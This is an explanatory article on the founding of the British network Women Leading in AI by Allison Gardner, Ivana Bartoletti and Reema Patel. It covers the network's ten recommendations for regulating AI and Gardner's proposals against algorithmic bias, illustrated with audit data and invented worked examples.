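# Allison Gardner and the founding of Women Leading in AI

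## How and why the network was founded in 2018

Women Leading in AI is a British network that campaigns for artificial intelligence (AI) to be regulated and for women to take part in decisions about it. Allison Gardner, Ivana Bartoletti and Reema Patel founded it in 2018. At the time, Gardner taught at Keele University in Staffordshire and was a councillor in Newcastle-under-Lyme. She has been the Labour MP for Stoke-on-Trent South since July 2024.

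Her subject was bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer. She had completed a doctorate at the University of Manchester in 2016 on predicting amyloid mutations, which make proteins clump together in ways linked to disease. At Keele, she researched machine learning for disease prediction, according to Finding Ada's profile *Dr Allison Gardner*. Machine-learning programs find patterns in past examples and apply them to new cases, instead of following rules that somebody has written out. JUMP's speaker biography *Allison Gardner* also lists a seat on her council's health scrutiny committee and work on IEEE P7003, a project by the international engineers' association IEEE to write a standard on bias in algorithms.

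Bartoletti was a privacy specialist and chaired the women's network of the Fabian Society, a think tank affiliated to the Labour Party. Her field changed on 25 May 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect across the European Union, which then included Britain. It sets rules for how organisations collect and use personal data, and gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions with serious effects made by a computer alone. Britain had no law on AI as such, so the GDPR was one of the few legal tools available.

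Gardner described Patel as a fellow councillor in a July 2020 interview with Response-ability.tech, the website of a conference on technology and anthropology. Patel's background was in public policy, and she had led projects that brought members of the public into policy decisions. In 2018 she joined the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, in the team that set up the Ada Lovelace Institute to study how data and AI affect society, according to the site's *Reema Patel* page.

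### The evidence of bias in early 2018

In that interview Gardner said the network was founded as AI was becoming a public issue. She credited two computer scientists, Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, with showing how badly AI systems could go wrong. They studied algorithmic bias, which means systematic errors in an automated system that disadvantage some groups more than others. Such errors can occur even when the programmer is not prejudiced. A machine-learning system typically adjusts itself to reduce its total number of mistakes on the examples it learns from. If few of those examples show dark-skinned women, mistakes on dark-skinned women add little to the total, and a developer who looks only at the overall score may never notice those mistakes.

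In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label photographed faces as male or female. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two existing collections of test photographs, so the researchers built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because women held a large share of the seats and the populations together span the range of skin colour. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker.

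The table gives the share of faces in each group that each program labelled with the wrong sex.

| Program | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's program was right almost 94% of the time overall, and a company could fairly advertise that. The problem shows only under disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting accuracy for each group as well as overall. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the portraits but between 61% and 72% of the errors.

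Poor photographs might have explained this gap, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the count on the South African portraits, which were of comparable quality and covered the widest range of skin types. Microsoft's program made no mistakes there on men of any skin type or on lighter-skinned women, but it mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women. The cause of the gap is less certain, because the companies did not disclose which photographs they had used to train their programs. The researchers acknowledged that dark skin might be correlated with face shapes or styles of appearance that were rare in the training data. Gardner believed that many such errors went back to teams without enough women or people from ethnic minorities, but *Gender Shades* did not examine who had built the programs, so it provides no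 evidence for or against her view.

The figures in the table are out of date. A follow-up audit in 2019 found that the companies named had updated their programs and substantially narrowed the gaps, according to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026). Other programs still do badly. In a test on AI-generated faces in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), InsightFace and DeepFace labelled Black women correctly in only 32.5% to 58.5% of cases, depending on the program and the set of images. A third program, FairFace, scored at least 95.5% for women of every race. Because the faces were artificial, these rates aren't comparable with those from 2018. But FairFace was given the same task as the other two programs, so such large gaps are avoidable.

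Police forces mostly rely on a different technology, face recognition, which compares photographs to decide whether they show the same person. It can miss a true match or wrongly match two strangers. *FRTE Demographics*, a page by the US standards institute NIST, tracks how both errors vary with age, sex and race. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that differences between groups persisted in NIST's September 2026 results.

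In Britain, the Home Office admitted in December 2025 that the tool police use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database was biased. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that, in tests at a lower accuracy setting, the rate of false matches was 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects, 5.5% for black subjects and 9.9% for black women. The Home Office replied that it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news report republished by the AI Incident Database. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police had known of the problem for over a year and had lobbied to use the biased system because a more accurate version produced fewer suspects. The data protection regulator learned of the bias only days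 before it was reported, which its deputy commissioner called "disappointing" in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

### From a complaint to a conference

Buolamwini and Gebru presented their results in late February 2018. In March, Bartoletti published an opinion article in the *Guardian* urging women to act before men alone shaped the technology. It is hard to say how much the article contributed to the network's founding, because Gardner did not mention it when she told Response-ability.tech how the three of them began.

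Gardner met Bartoletti and Patel at the Fabian Society. People in politics were already discussing how to regulate AI. "I got a little mad," she said, because many of the policy people talking about AI, though not Bartoletti and Patel, did not understand it. In her view, the others made two mistakes. They accepted the "black box" argument, that nobody can explain how an AI system reaches its decisions, and they treated bias as a matter of data alone. Bias can also come from a developer's choices about which problem to solve, which features of a person the model may use and how to measure success, or from the customer's staff using the finished product in ways its makers never intended. Gardner thought the discussion should include somebody who had built these models.

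Her argument about data was stronger than her argument about the black box. By 2020 she considered the black-box argument "pretty much debunked". That claim goes too far for large neural networks, whose workings researchers can still only partly explain, but it is much easier to defend for the smaller models common in disease prediction.

Bartoletti wanted to act on the complaint, and the organisers settled on a conference with only women speaking. It took place at the London School of Economics. Jersey Finance's *Meet the female leaders and influencers of Artificial Intelligence* gives the date as 22 May 2018. Alexsis Wintour, a business executive who attended, wrote the fullest report of the day, which Digital Jersey also published under the same title in 2018. Neither Wintour nor Gardner gave a headcount, though Gardner recalled more interest than the organisers had expected.

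The speakers came from well beyond computer science. Seema Malhotra, a Labour MP and president of the Fabian Women's Network, talked about children who would grow up with AI. Kate Bell of the Trades Union Congress spoke about weak productivity and insecure work. Catherine Colebrook, chief economist of the Institute for Public Policy Research, cited research that women are less likely than men to look for a different kind of job. Wintour inferred that women in low-skilled work might not retrain and that automation could leave them behind. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, argued against treating an AI system as a legal person because the punishment that deters humans means nothing to a machine. The industry body techUK, the government funding agency Innovate UK and the insurer Direct Line also sent speakers.

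Much of the day, then, concerned jobs, law and schooling, and biased software was one topic among several. Wintour's report does include two questions that the network took up in its later campaign: whether somebody should check algorithms for bias, and whether the law should require AI to reflect the diversity of its users. The network answered both in the ten recommendations it launched in Parliament in 2019.

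### Aims and working rules

Gardner told Response-ability.tech that the network had two aims. It was to "drive for proper regulation" and to give women a place to talk about their experience and help one another be heard. When she was invited to speak because of her role, she felt she should be passing such chances to other women, and she admitted that the balance was hard to strike. The same conference's biography of Bartoletti, *Ivana Bartoletti*, emphasizes the first aim and calls the network a lobby group meant to push industry and politicians toward clear rules for AI.

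Gardner credited the network's lobbying access to good relations across the parties, which she attributed partly to her own and Patel's work as councillors. She named two bodies in Parliament that the network could reach, the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee and the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI. The first was a select committee, an official body of MPs that takes evidence, questions ministers and publishes reports to which the government is expected to reply. The second is an informal group of MPs and peers from different parties who share an interest in the subject. Such groups have no official powers and are useful to campaigners mostly for the introductions they provide.

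Gardner said the network was "not party political", and she felt strongly about it. This seems to have applied more to whom the network would work with than to its founders' backgrounds. The three founders met through a Labour-affiliated society, Gardner was a Labour councillor, and the MP who spoke at the first conference was a Labour member and a Fabian. But the conference programme included both trade unionists and business, and by October Bartoletti was due on a panel about legal liability with Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat peer who had chaired the House of Lords committee on AI.

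The network's events were free so that anyone could afford to come. Running an annual conference without charging for tickets was a great deal of work, and the speakers were unpaid, which Gardner called "in a lot ways unethical in itself". This was awkward for a group that existed to advance women, since the women on the platform were working for nothing. Gardner offered no solution, but she told her interviewers that their conference had got the balance right and that the network had learned from it.

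### Who founded it

Gardner names three co-founders, but the biographies do not all agree. Internet Governance Forum's *Ivana Bartoletti* describes Bartoletti as the "founder", as does RegHorizon's *Ivana Bartoletti*, which says she launched the network in May 2018. *Ivana Bartoletti*, a profile from her former employer Deloitte, says "co-founded", as does her entry in AI Magazine's *Top100 Women 2026* (2026). Gardner's biographies are also inconsistent. JUMP has "Founder" in the heading and "a co-founder" in the text. Organisers often shorten the biographies speakers send them, so the missing "co-" is weak evidence that anybody claimed sole credit.

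Documents from 2018 are a better guide to who did what. In a report for Digital Jersey published two weeks after the conference, Wintour credits Gardner with organising it and Bartoletti with chairing it. That fits Gardner's recollection that she made the complaint and Bartoletti pushed for them to act on it. All three women appear in the proposed programme of a technology conference that October, Cooley's *AI Conference* (2018), but only Gardner is listed under the network's name, as its co-founder. Bartoletti is listed under the Fabian Women's Network and Patel under the Ada Lovelace Institute. Keele University also called Gardner a co-founder in August 2019.

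Patel's role is the least clear. Gardner counts her as a founder and credits her with some of the network's political contacts, but Wintour's report does not mention her, and her own biography at Response-ability.tech omits the network. Imogen Parker of the Nuffield Foundation spoke at the conference about the plans for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which Patel was helping to set up that year. Patel may have arranged Parker's talk, though no account of the day mentions it.

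## The ten recommendations launched in Parliament in 2019

The network turned the questions from its first conference into a report, *10 Principles of Responsible AI*, and launched it at the Houses of Parliament in 2019. The fullest account of the evening is *Women Leading in AI puts forth 10 principles for responsible AI*, by Best Practice AI, a London consultancy that helps organisations adopt AI. The account lists all ten recommendations but doesn't give the day or month of the launch.

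Bartoletti opened the evening to a full room. Joanna Bryson spoke, as she had in 2018. The other speakers included Lord Clement-Jones, Sue Daley of techUK, Reema Patel of the Ada Lovelace Institute and Jo Stevens, a Labour MP on the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee. Roger Taylor spoke last. He chaired the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a new government advisory body, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2019).

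None of them seems to have opposed regulation, but they differed over its form. Stevens thought the big technology companies had used up their chance to regulate themselves. Her committee called that February for a compulsory code under an independent regulator, as the Institute for the Future of Work (2019) noted. Daley wanted any regulator to grow out of an existing institution, because a new one might add complexity and duplicate others' work. Clement-Jones argued that rules can create commercial opportunities, contrary to the common fear that they drive business away. He had long seen AI ethics as an opening for Britain, and in a statement quoted by UnBias (2018), a university research project on algorithms, he said the country could "lead the international community in AI's ethical development". Taylor pointed out that the people most affected by a decision often have little say in what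 counts as fair.

Gardner's part in the report is undocumented. Best Practice AI names no authors and does not mention her among the speakers. Several of the recommendations resemble proposals she made in her own name a year later. She may well have helped write them, but she could equally have taken them up afterwards.

The coverage was friendly and rather thin. 7wData's *Women Leading In AI (WLinAI) Demand Tough Controls On Discriminatory Algorithms* (2019), a repost of a press article, presented the recommendations as a model for other countries too. Villegas, in *Women Confront AI Discrimination*, called them "quite reasonable as a conversation starter". Neither piece examined how the recommendations would work. Gardner, Bartoletti and Patel attended a Cambridge workshop on AI and gender on 20 February 2019, but the resulting report, Collett and Dillon's *AI and Gender* (2019), did not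 discuss the ten recommendations.

### What the network asked for

In the network's order, and in shortened form, the government should:

1. regulate the deployment of AI in the way it regulates medicines;
2. establish an AI regulator, working alongside the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, to audit algorithms, investigate complaints and issue fines;
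3. create a Certificate of Fairness for AI systems, with a quality mark to display it;
4. require algorithmic impact assessments from organisations whose AI systems significantly affect individuals;
5. require public bodies that use AI for certain purposes to tell people that a machine made the decision, how it did so and what would have to change for a different result;
6. reduce the liability of companies that hold the certificate;
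7. make organisations publish the effect of AI on their workforce and offer retraining to employees whose jobs they automate;
8. make companies pay into a digital skills fund for employees they cannot redeploy;
9. carry out an audit of the skills that AI will require;
10. set up an education and training programme to supply those skills, including data ethics and a scheme to bring young women and other underrepresented groups into technology.

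### Before the system goes live

Suppose a council wants to buy a program that gives every housing benefit claim a fraud score from 0 to 100. If a claim scores above 70, the council will suspend payment until an investigator reviews it. The supplier trained the program on the council's old fraud cases. For years the investigators had looked hardest at lone parents, most of whom are women, so they found more fraud among them. The program therefore treats being a lone parent as a warning sign. Bryson had this kind of problem in mind when she said at the launch that "data is computation done in advance". The old case files contain the results of earlier decisions, including the unfair ones.

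The council would first have to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment. This is a documented check, made before and during use, of whom the system may harm and how the council will prevent that harm. Suppose the council runs the program on 10,000 old claims that its staff have already checked by hand.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 100 | 100 |
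| Fraudulent claims the program flags | 60 | 60 |
| Honest claims the program flags | 440 | 190 |

The program gives the right answer on 9,290 of the 10,000 claims, or about 93%, and it catches fraud equally well among women and men. It would stop the payments of 9% of honest women but only 4% of honest men. As in *Gender Shades*, the problem shows only when the results for each group are evaluated separately.

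Data protection law already required something similar. Collett and Dillon point to Article 35 of the GDPR, under which an organisation must assess the impact on personal data when its processing is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. A council could comply with a document mostly about privacy and data security. At the Cambridge workshop, the legal scholar Nóra Ni Loideain discussed the need for such assessments to cover a product's effects on society as well as privacy. The network's recommendation seems most useful as a way to make that wider check compulsory.

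Under the medicines model, the council or its supplier would need permission before using the program. A company that wants to sell a new medicine in Britain must show a regulator the results of its trials. The regulator licenses the medicine for stated uses and keeps collecting reports of side effects. A similar system for the council's program would reverse the burden of proof. The supplier would have to show that the program is fit to use before it affects anyone's rent, whereas without licensing a claimant has to show that it has harmed her, usually with no access to the figures in the table. According to UNESCO's *Artificial Intelligence and Gender Equality* (2020), several of the experts it consulted also drew parallels with the review of drugs.

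One problem with applying the model to software is that a program, unlike a tablet, can change after the regulator approves it. A supplier may retrain a fraud program every month, and each new version can make different mistakes. If the regulator has to approve every version, urgent fixes, including fixes for bias, will be delayed. If it approves only the first, the licence will soon cover a version that is no longer in use. Even an unchanged program can become less accurate, for example when a recession brings in thousands of people who have never claimed before.

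This is more a reason to change the licence than to give it up. The regulator could approve the program with a limit on how much the share of honest claimants flagged may differ between groups, say two percentage points. The supplier would test every update and go back to the regulator only if the program broke the limit. Gardner proposed part of this to UNESCO in 2020, when she called for periodic retesting on data that the developers had not used for training. Such tests would show that an update had altered the program's behaviour, but they would reveal a change in the claimants only if the council also kept adding recent claims to the test data.

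The recommendation on medicines is also too broad. It covers the deployment of AI in general, and licensing every spam filter would waste time. Impact assessments were to apply only to systems with a significant effect on individuals, and the same threshold would make sense for licences. Gardner's 2020 version was narrower still, requiring the regulator's approval only if the assessment had found a significant risk.

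### What the claimant is told and who can investigate

If the council goes ahead and the program suspends a woman's payments, the recommendation on public bodies requires the council to tell her that a machine made the decision, explain it, and tell her what would have produced a different result. The council might write that her score was 74, that two changes of address and a new bank account had raised it, and that with one change of address it would have been 66.

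An explanation of this kind lets her check for errors and point them out, for example if the council has counted the same move twice. It is also useful when it cites something she can't reasonably change. If the council wrote that her score would have been 58 had she lived with a partner, the letter would be good evidence for a discrimination complaint. The council would object that fraudsters could learn from such letters how to stay below 70. That is a fair concern, and it may be why the network limited the duty to "particular purposes", though the list of recommendations does not specify them.

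A larger gap in the wording is that the duty applies only when machines make the decision. The suspension in this example is plainly a machine's decision, but the council could ask an officer to confirm each one and then argue that a person had decided. This arrangement, known as a human in the loop, protects the claimant only if the officer can and does overrule the program. An officer who confirms all 50 suspensions on a Monday morning gives the claimants no protection and lets the council argue that the duty doesn't apply. Gardner's later idea of an info mark would close this gap, because it was to cover any decision in which an algorithm was used.

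If the claimant was not satisfied, she could turn to the regulator, which could take up her complaint, audit the program and fine the council for breaking data protection, equality or human rights law. The regulator was also meant to ensure that organisations explained their algorithms fully to users and opened them to public scrutiny.

Daley's objection applies here, because in 2019 this claimant could already turn to several bodies. The ICO could audit organisations and fine them under the GDPR. The Equality and Human Rights Commission could investigate discrimination, an ombudsman dealt with maladministration by councils, and a tribunal heard benefit appeals. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was also working on the subject. The minister Margot James told MPs on 13 February that one of the Centre's first two projects would be on bias in algorithmic decisions, in an answer reproduced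 in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

But none of these bodies could do the whole job. The Centre gave advice but could not punish anyone. The equality commission could not issue fines, so fines for breaches of equality law would have been new. The tribunal could restore one woman's benefit without learning that the program was flagging honest women at more than twice the rate of honest men. Some academics at the time thought Britain needed a dedicated body. Collett and Dillon cite Jude Browne, who noted that Britain had the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority to regulate fertility treatment but no such body for AI, and blamed the government's preference for economic growth.

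Daley and the network may have disagreed less than it seemed. The network asked for a "regulatory function", which could be a department of the ICO with extra staff and powers. Her objection is a good argument against a new institution, but a weak one against giving somebody the power to inspect the council's program and fine the council for discrimination.

### The certificate and its reward

The Certificate of Fairness was to have a mark like the Kitemark, the British symbol showing that a product has passed independent tests. It seems to have been voluntary, since the network offered companies a reward for earning it. Each industry would set its own criteria, as with food labelling.

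Food is an easier case, because two laboratories measuring the salt in a loaf will get nearly the same answer. Collett and Dillon counted more than twenty definitions of fairness in academic use, some concerned with groups and others with individuals. The choice of definition can decide whether a product passes. The recruitment firm pymetrics, quoted by UNESCO, uses the "four-fifths" rule from American employment regulations, under which a hiring test that passes 50 of 100 men must pass at least 40 of 100 women. The council's program leaves 95% of men's claims and 90% of women's unflagged. The women's rate is about 95% of the men's, so the program passes the four-fifths test comfortably. It fails badly if the test is whether honest women and honest men run the same risk of a suspended payment.

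Suppliers who define their own criteria will be tempted to choose a test that their products already pass. Taylor's remark about who gets to decide what is fair applies here, because benefit claimants would have no say unless somebody gave them one. The government could deal with this by setting a minimum standard itself and leaving the industry to work out the technical details.

Reduced liability makes the choice of criteria matter more. Villegas singled out this incentive as a way of encouraging good conduct, and it gives a company a reason to submit its product to tests it could otherwise avoid. But the wrongly flagged woman might go two months without housing benefit, fall behind with her rent and lose her home. She could still claim full compensation if the certificate lowered the fine that the regulator can impose on the supplier, but if it lowered the compensation, she would bear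 part of the loss herself. The recommendation doesn't specify whether the network meant the fine or the compensation. Only a lower fine is compatible with the network's wider aim of protecting people from discriminatory systems.

It also differs from the medicines model. A British drug licence does not generally protect the manufacturer from claims by patients injured by the drug. The public accepts early approval partly because patients can still sue if the regulator has missed something.

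Clement-Jones's argument about markets is strongest for the certificate. A council can't easily inspect the software it buys. If a careful supplier and a careless one both promise fairness, the council will probably take the cheaper offer, and the careful supplier gains nothing from the money it spent on testing. A certificate that the careless supplier couldn't get would give the careful one a selling point and create work for auditors. This depends on strict criteria. If every product could get the certificate, the council still couldn't tell the two suppliers apart, and the certificate's cost would be added to the price.

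### Jobs, training and the place of women

The four remaining recommendations concern work and skills. If the program replaced eight of the council's twelve claims staff, the council would have to publish that fact and offer the eight retraining. If it found other posts for only five, an employer would owe a contribution to a digital skills fund for the other three, but that recommendation covers only "companies". The council may therefore owe nothing, while a private contractor doing the same work would have to pay. Either employer could also argue that it had cut the jobs to save money and that the software had little to do with it, so the government would need a rule for deciding when AI had caused a redundancy.

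Only the last of the ten recommendations explicitly mentions women. This is surprising for a women's network, especially given how Bartoletti introduced the report. "We need to stop churning out algorithms which discriminate against women and minorities," she said in the article that 7wData reposted. She also objected to virtual assistants with subservient female personalities, which none of the ten recommendations directly addresses.

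The others serve equality indirectly. An impact assessment can find the 440 honest women in the table, and a regulator with powers under equality law can act on that finding. But the recommendations on assessment and certification do not explicitly require disaggregated evaluation, so a council could test only for overall accuracy and claim to have done its assessment. The duties on retraining matter to women because of the jobs they hold. UNESCO cites research by the International Monetary Fund and the Institute for Women's Policy Research that women are at significantly higher risk than men of losing their jobs to automation, because women do most of the clerical, bookkeeping and cashier work.

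The scheme for young women addressed a shortage of women in technology. Collett and Dillon cite evidence that women made up 17% of Britain's technology workers and 7% of its computer science students. In a survey of 2,000 A-level students by the consultancy PwC, 61% of the young men and 27% of the young women said they would consider a career in technology. Only 6% of the young women said anyone had suggested one to them.

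Anonymous selection may be more effective than encouragement. Teens in AI, a British programme for 12- to 18-year-olds, tried gender targets and scholarships for girls, but about 90% of those it accepted were still boys. When it then hid applicants' identities from selectors, half the places went to girls, and more girls began to apply. This is one organisation's experience without a control group, but it suggests that the government should examine how courses and employers select people, as well as how many young women want to join.

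## What Gardner argued as the network's co-founder

Gardner gave her views in talks, interviews and articles between 2019 and 2022, and she did not always speak for the network. On 9 July 2019 she joined a panel at Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, on how to stop AI from amplifying discrimination when few women help to design it. Chatham House's *Shaping the Future We Want* (2019) lists her as a Keele lecturer and co-founder of the network. Horton (2019), in *Undercurrents Summer Special*, introduced her the same way for a podcast on preventing bias that August. In Keele University's *Keele academic discusses women and AI at Chatham House*, she said women were "most likely to be negatively affected" by biased AI, but she gave no figures.

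Most of her proposals come from the July 2020 interview with Response-ability.tech, where she discussed the network's work but generally argued in the first person. That September she wrote an article for The Conversation, which publishes academics' writing for the general public. She signed it with both her university and network titles, and presented one proposal, the info mark, as the network's own. Her two journal articles, from 2021 and 2022, list only her university post, so they are better read as her work as a researcher.

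### From the team to the hospital ward

Gardner told Response-ability.tech that a lack of diversity was "one of the fundamental reasons" for algorithmic bias. She argued that bias can enter before any data is collected, when a team chooses which problem to work on, because people tend to notice the problems they have met themselves. She wanted developers to ask whether their chosen problem was biased and which problems they had never thought of. *Bias in artificial intelligence algorithms and recommendations for mitigation*, a review of medical AI, similarly argues that developers who define a problem without thinking about inclusion may build a tool that serves only some patients.

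The team then chooses its data. About this step, Gardner asked where the data came from, what share of the people in it were women or from ethnic minorities, and whether the system would be used somewhere quite different. Medical data are often lopsided. *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* examined 374 instruments that help clinicians make decisions and found that 242 of them, or 65%, had been developed on more men than women. Some of these imbalances may be legitimate, since certain conditions are more common in men.

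Developers also choose what a program should predict. *Ethical funding for trustworthy AI* (Gardner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes an American program that was meant to find patients who needed extra care. It used the cost of a patient's treatment as a measure of illness. American hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated how ill Black patients were. This cut the number of Black patients it selected for extra care by more than half. Such an error can happen without anyone being prejudiced, and Gardner claims that a mixed team is more likely to notice that spending is a poor measure of need.

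Finally, a hospital starts using the program, and its errors become routine. Staff may accept whatever the program recommends. Gardner gave the example of an algorithm that diagnosed children's diseases better than trainee doctors but worse than senior doctors. She thought trainees who relied on it would improve at first but might never become as good as their seniors. She also described an American hospital whose program for allocating beds discriminated against minority patients even though its developers had tried hard to avoid bias. The hospital was monitoring the results and soon corrected the program. That case supports her warning about deployment but fits less well with the argument about teams, because monitoring caught an error that careful development had missed.

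### Biased programmers or biased data

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested part of this argument on about 400 machine-learning engineers, most of them on a university training course and the rest freelancers. Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's scores in a maths test from the biographical details in a job application. The engineers then applied their programs to 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew. The researchers assigned them at random to one of four conditions:

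- training data that left out some kinds of people, as real data often do;
- training data without that flaw;
- the flawed data, with a reminder that algorithms can be biased;
- the flawed data, with the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting the flaw.

To look for discrimination, the researchers also had the programs score pairs of applicants who were identical except for their sex.

Biased predictions came mostly from biased data. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder when they had it. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic, but did little to reduce bias. The guide reduced bias among engineers who understood and followed it, but most did not, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or engineers from minorities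 wrote less biased programs.

This is strong evidence against the simple idea that hiring more women programmers will make software fairer. But the same experiment gives another reason for mixed teams. Two men's programs tended to make more similar errors than a man's and a woman's. Averaging the predictions of two equally accurate programs halves the average squared error if their errors are unrelated, but changes nothing if their errors are identical. The benefit is greater accuracy, and a more accurate prediction can still be unfair to one group.

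The experiment did not test the earlier part of Gardner's argument. The researchers chose the problem and supplied the data, the two decisions she thought a narrow team would get wrong. The engineers also worked alone, and only about 5% of them were Black or Latino, too few to show much about those groups. If anything, the finding that data matter most makes it more important who chooses the data.

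Newer studies, which look at teams, support her view more. *The role of team diversity in AI systems development* (2026) studied real workplaces and identified six roles that diversity plays, such as questioning assumptions and revealing hidden problems in data. It concludes only that diversity "might help" to reduce bias. *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) treats a homogeneous team as a warning sign of bias, and its idea of diversity includes experience and background as well as demographics. *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (2026), an experiment on how developers rank a program's requirements, reports a positive effect at a stage that Cowgill's team left out.

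A mixed team probably helps when people are deciding what to build and which data to use. But it is a poor substitute for testing the finished program, because such a team can still produce biased software.

### A predictor that misses Black women

Gardner's example shows what such a test should look for. She asked her interviewers to imagine that a prediction algorithm had missed a Black woman's heart attack. She said doctors sometimes miss the diagnosis in Black women too, because the women's symptoms can differ. The numbers below are invented and describe 1,000 patients who all had heart attacks.

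| | Black women | Everyone else | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Detected | 60 | 837 | 897 |
| Missed | 40 | 63 | 103 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 93% | 89.7% |

Black women are a tenth of the patients but account for 39% of the missed heart attacks. The overall detection rate of almost 90% doesn't show this, and it gives the developer little reason to help them. An update that found 18 more heart attacks among everyone else and no more among Black women would raise the overall rate to 91.5% and make the product look better.

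Disaggregated evaluation reveals the problem if the test includes enough people from each group. With 100 Black women, the true detection rate plausibly lies between about 50% and 69%. If the developer had tested only ten and detected six, the range would be roughly 31% to 83%, too wide to show how bad the program is. The developer should also report false alarms for each group, because a program that sent every patient to hospital would detect every heart attack.

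### Making the money conditional

Gardner wanted funders to ask for this evidence before a developer built anything. She complained to Response-ability.tech that grant applications didn't seem to require a diverse team, data broken down by group or a tool whose results people could explain. She argued that applicants who could not show they were combating discrimination should get no money. "Suddenly you'll find that they will start sorting it out," she said. Finding Ada lists her as a panel member for the Artificial Intelligence Health and Care Award, so she had probably seen such applications.

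A year later she and four co-authors, two of them from the Health Foundation, a charity that funds research, drafted a form based on the idea. *Ethical funding for trustworthy AI* proposed that applicants write a Trustworthy AI Statement. They would have to justify using AI at all, describe the make-up of their team, document where the data came from, explain their fairness tests, and commit to reporting results by sex, age and race. The funder could reject an application that lacked a statement or seemed likely to produce unfair outcomes. Grant managers would later check whether applicants had kept their commitments.

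The draft is softer than what Gardner had said in the interview, where she spoke of "regulation requiring diverse teams". It calls for "equal and meaningful opportunities" for under-represented people to take part, which a team of men could offer without recruiting any women. The softer wording is sensible given the evidence from Cowgill's experiment, and the tests on the finished program matter more than a quota.

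The proposal had a precedent in the £1.5 billion Global Challenges Research Fund, which already required a statement on gender equality of up to 3,500 characters and could reject an application because of it. The authors also pointed to orchestras that put a screen between musicians and judges, and credited the screens with raising the share of women from 5% to 35%. The screens can't explain the whole rise, since more women were also training as musicians, but the comparison illustrates the authors' reasoning that it is easier to change a procedure than people's attitudes.

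Applicants can also fill in a form well and then ignore it. The authors acknowledged that there was a risk of "ethics-washing" and that some applicants might go to funders who asked fewer questions. A stronger version would hold back part of the grant until the team had published its results for each group, but even that would not affect companies that pay for their own research.

### Telling the patient and hearing her complaint

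If a hospital used the heart attack program anyway, the woman it had missed might never learn that it existed. Gardner argued for the info mark, a label to show her that a program had played a part, even if a doctor had made the final decision.

In the interview, Gardner wanted a law requiring the mark wherever an algorithm had contributed to a decision about a person. The network's version, which she described in *Don't write off algorithms*, covered only government services, systems and decisions. But it was more useful, because the mark would lead people to information about how the AI worked and what risks it carried. She also expected that people would see the mark everywhere, start asking questions and push the government to take more care.

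They might equally stop noticing the mark, as many people have with cookie notices on websites. A patient who does notice it learns only that a program was involved. She won't know that the program misses 40 of every 100 heart attacks in women like her unless the hospital publishes results for each group.

Two years later, in *Responsibility, Recourse, and Redress*, Gardner (2022) explained why information alone is often not enough. In August 2020 students protested in London against an algorithm that had set their A-level grades, which decide who gets into university. The exams regulator had been open about using it, all the students got their results on the same day, and many had families and schools able to support them. She compared them with a disabled person who loses support after a junior official follows a program's advice. That person is alone and may be ill or short of money. They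 may also not know that a program was involved, and Gardner wrote that people "cannot challenge what they do not know to exist."

An ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints free of charge, would help with what the info mark leaves out. Gardner asked for "a good ombudsman" in 2020 but did not say what powers the office should have. Route Fifty's *Make AI accountable by adding redress tools, researchers say* (2022) describes other researchers' proposal for an AI ombudsman who would settle disputes and keep a public record of incidents. The record would matter a great deal in the heart attack case. Every program misses some patients, so one woman's complaint looks like bad luck, but forty similar complaints on record would justify an investigation of the program.

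England already has an ombudsman for complaints about the National Health Service, so giving that office technical staff might be quicker than creating a new one. Either way, the need Gardner identified remains. Pi and Proctor (2025), in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, also argue that AI regulation concentrates on preventing harm and needs to add ways of remedying it.

### The decision not to deploy

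Gardner's work on IEEE P7003 dealt with a much earlier stage, when a developer can still abandon the product. She told Response-ability.tech that the draft standard centred on a risk analysis with a "go/no-go clause". Developers who still could not make the system ethical after the analysis would decide not to deploy it. She thought some companies were already doing this with face recognition.

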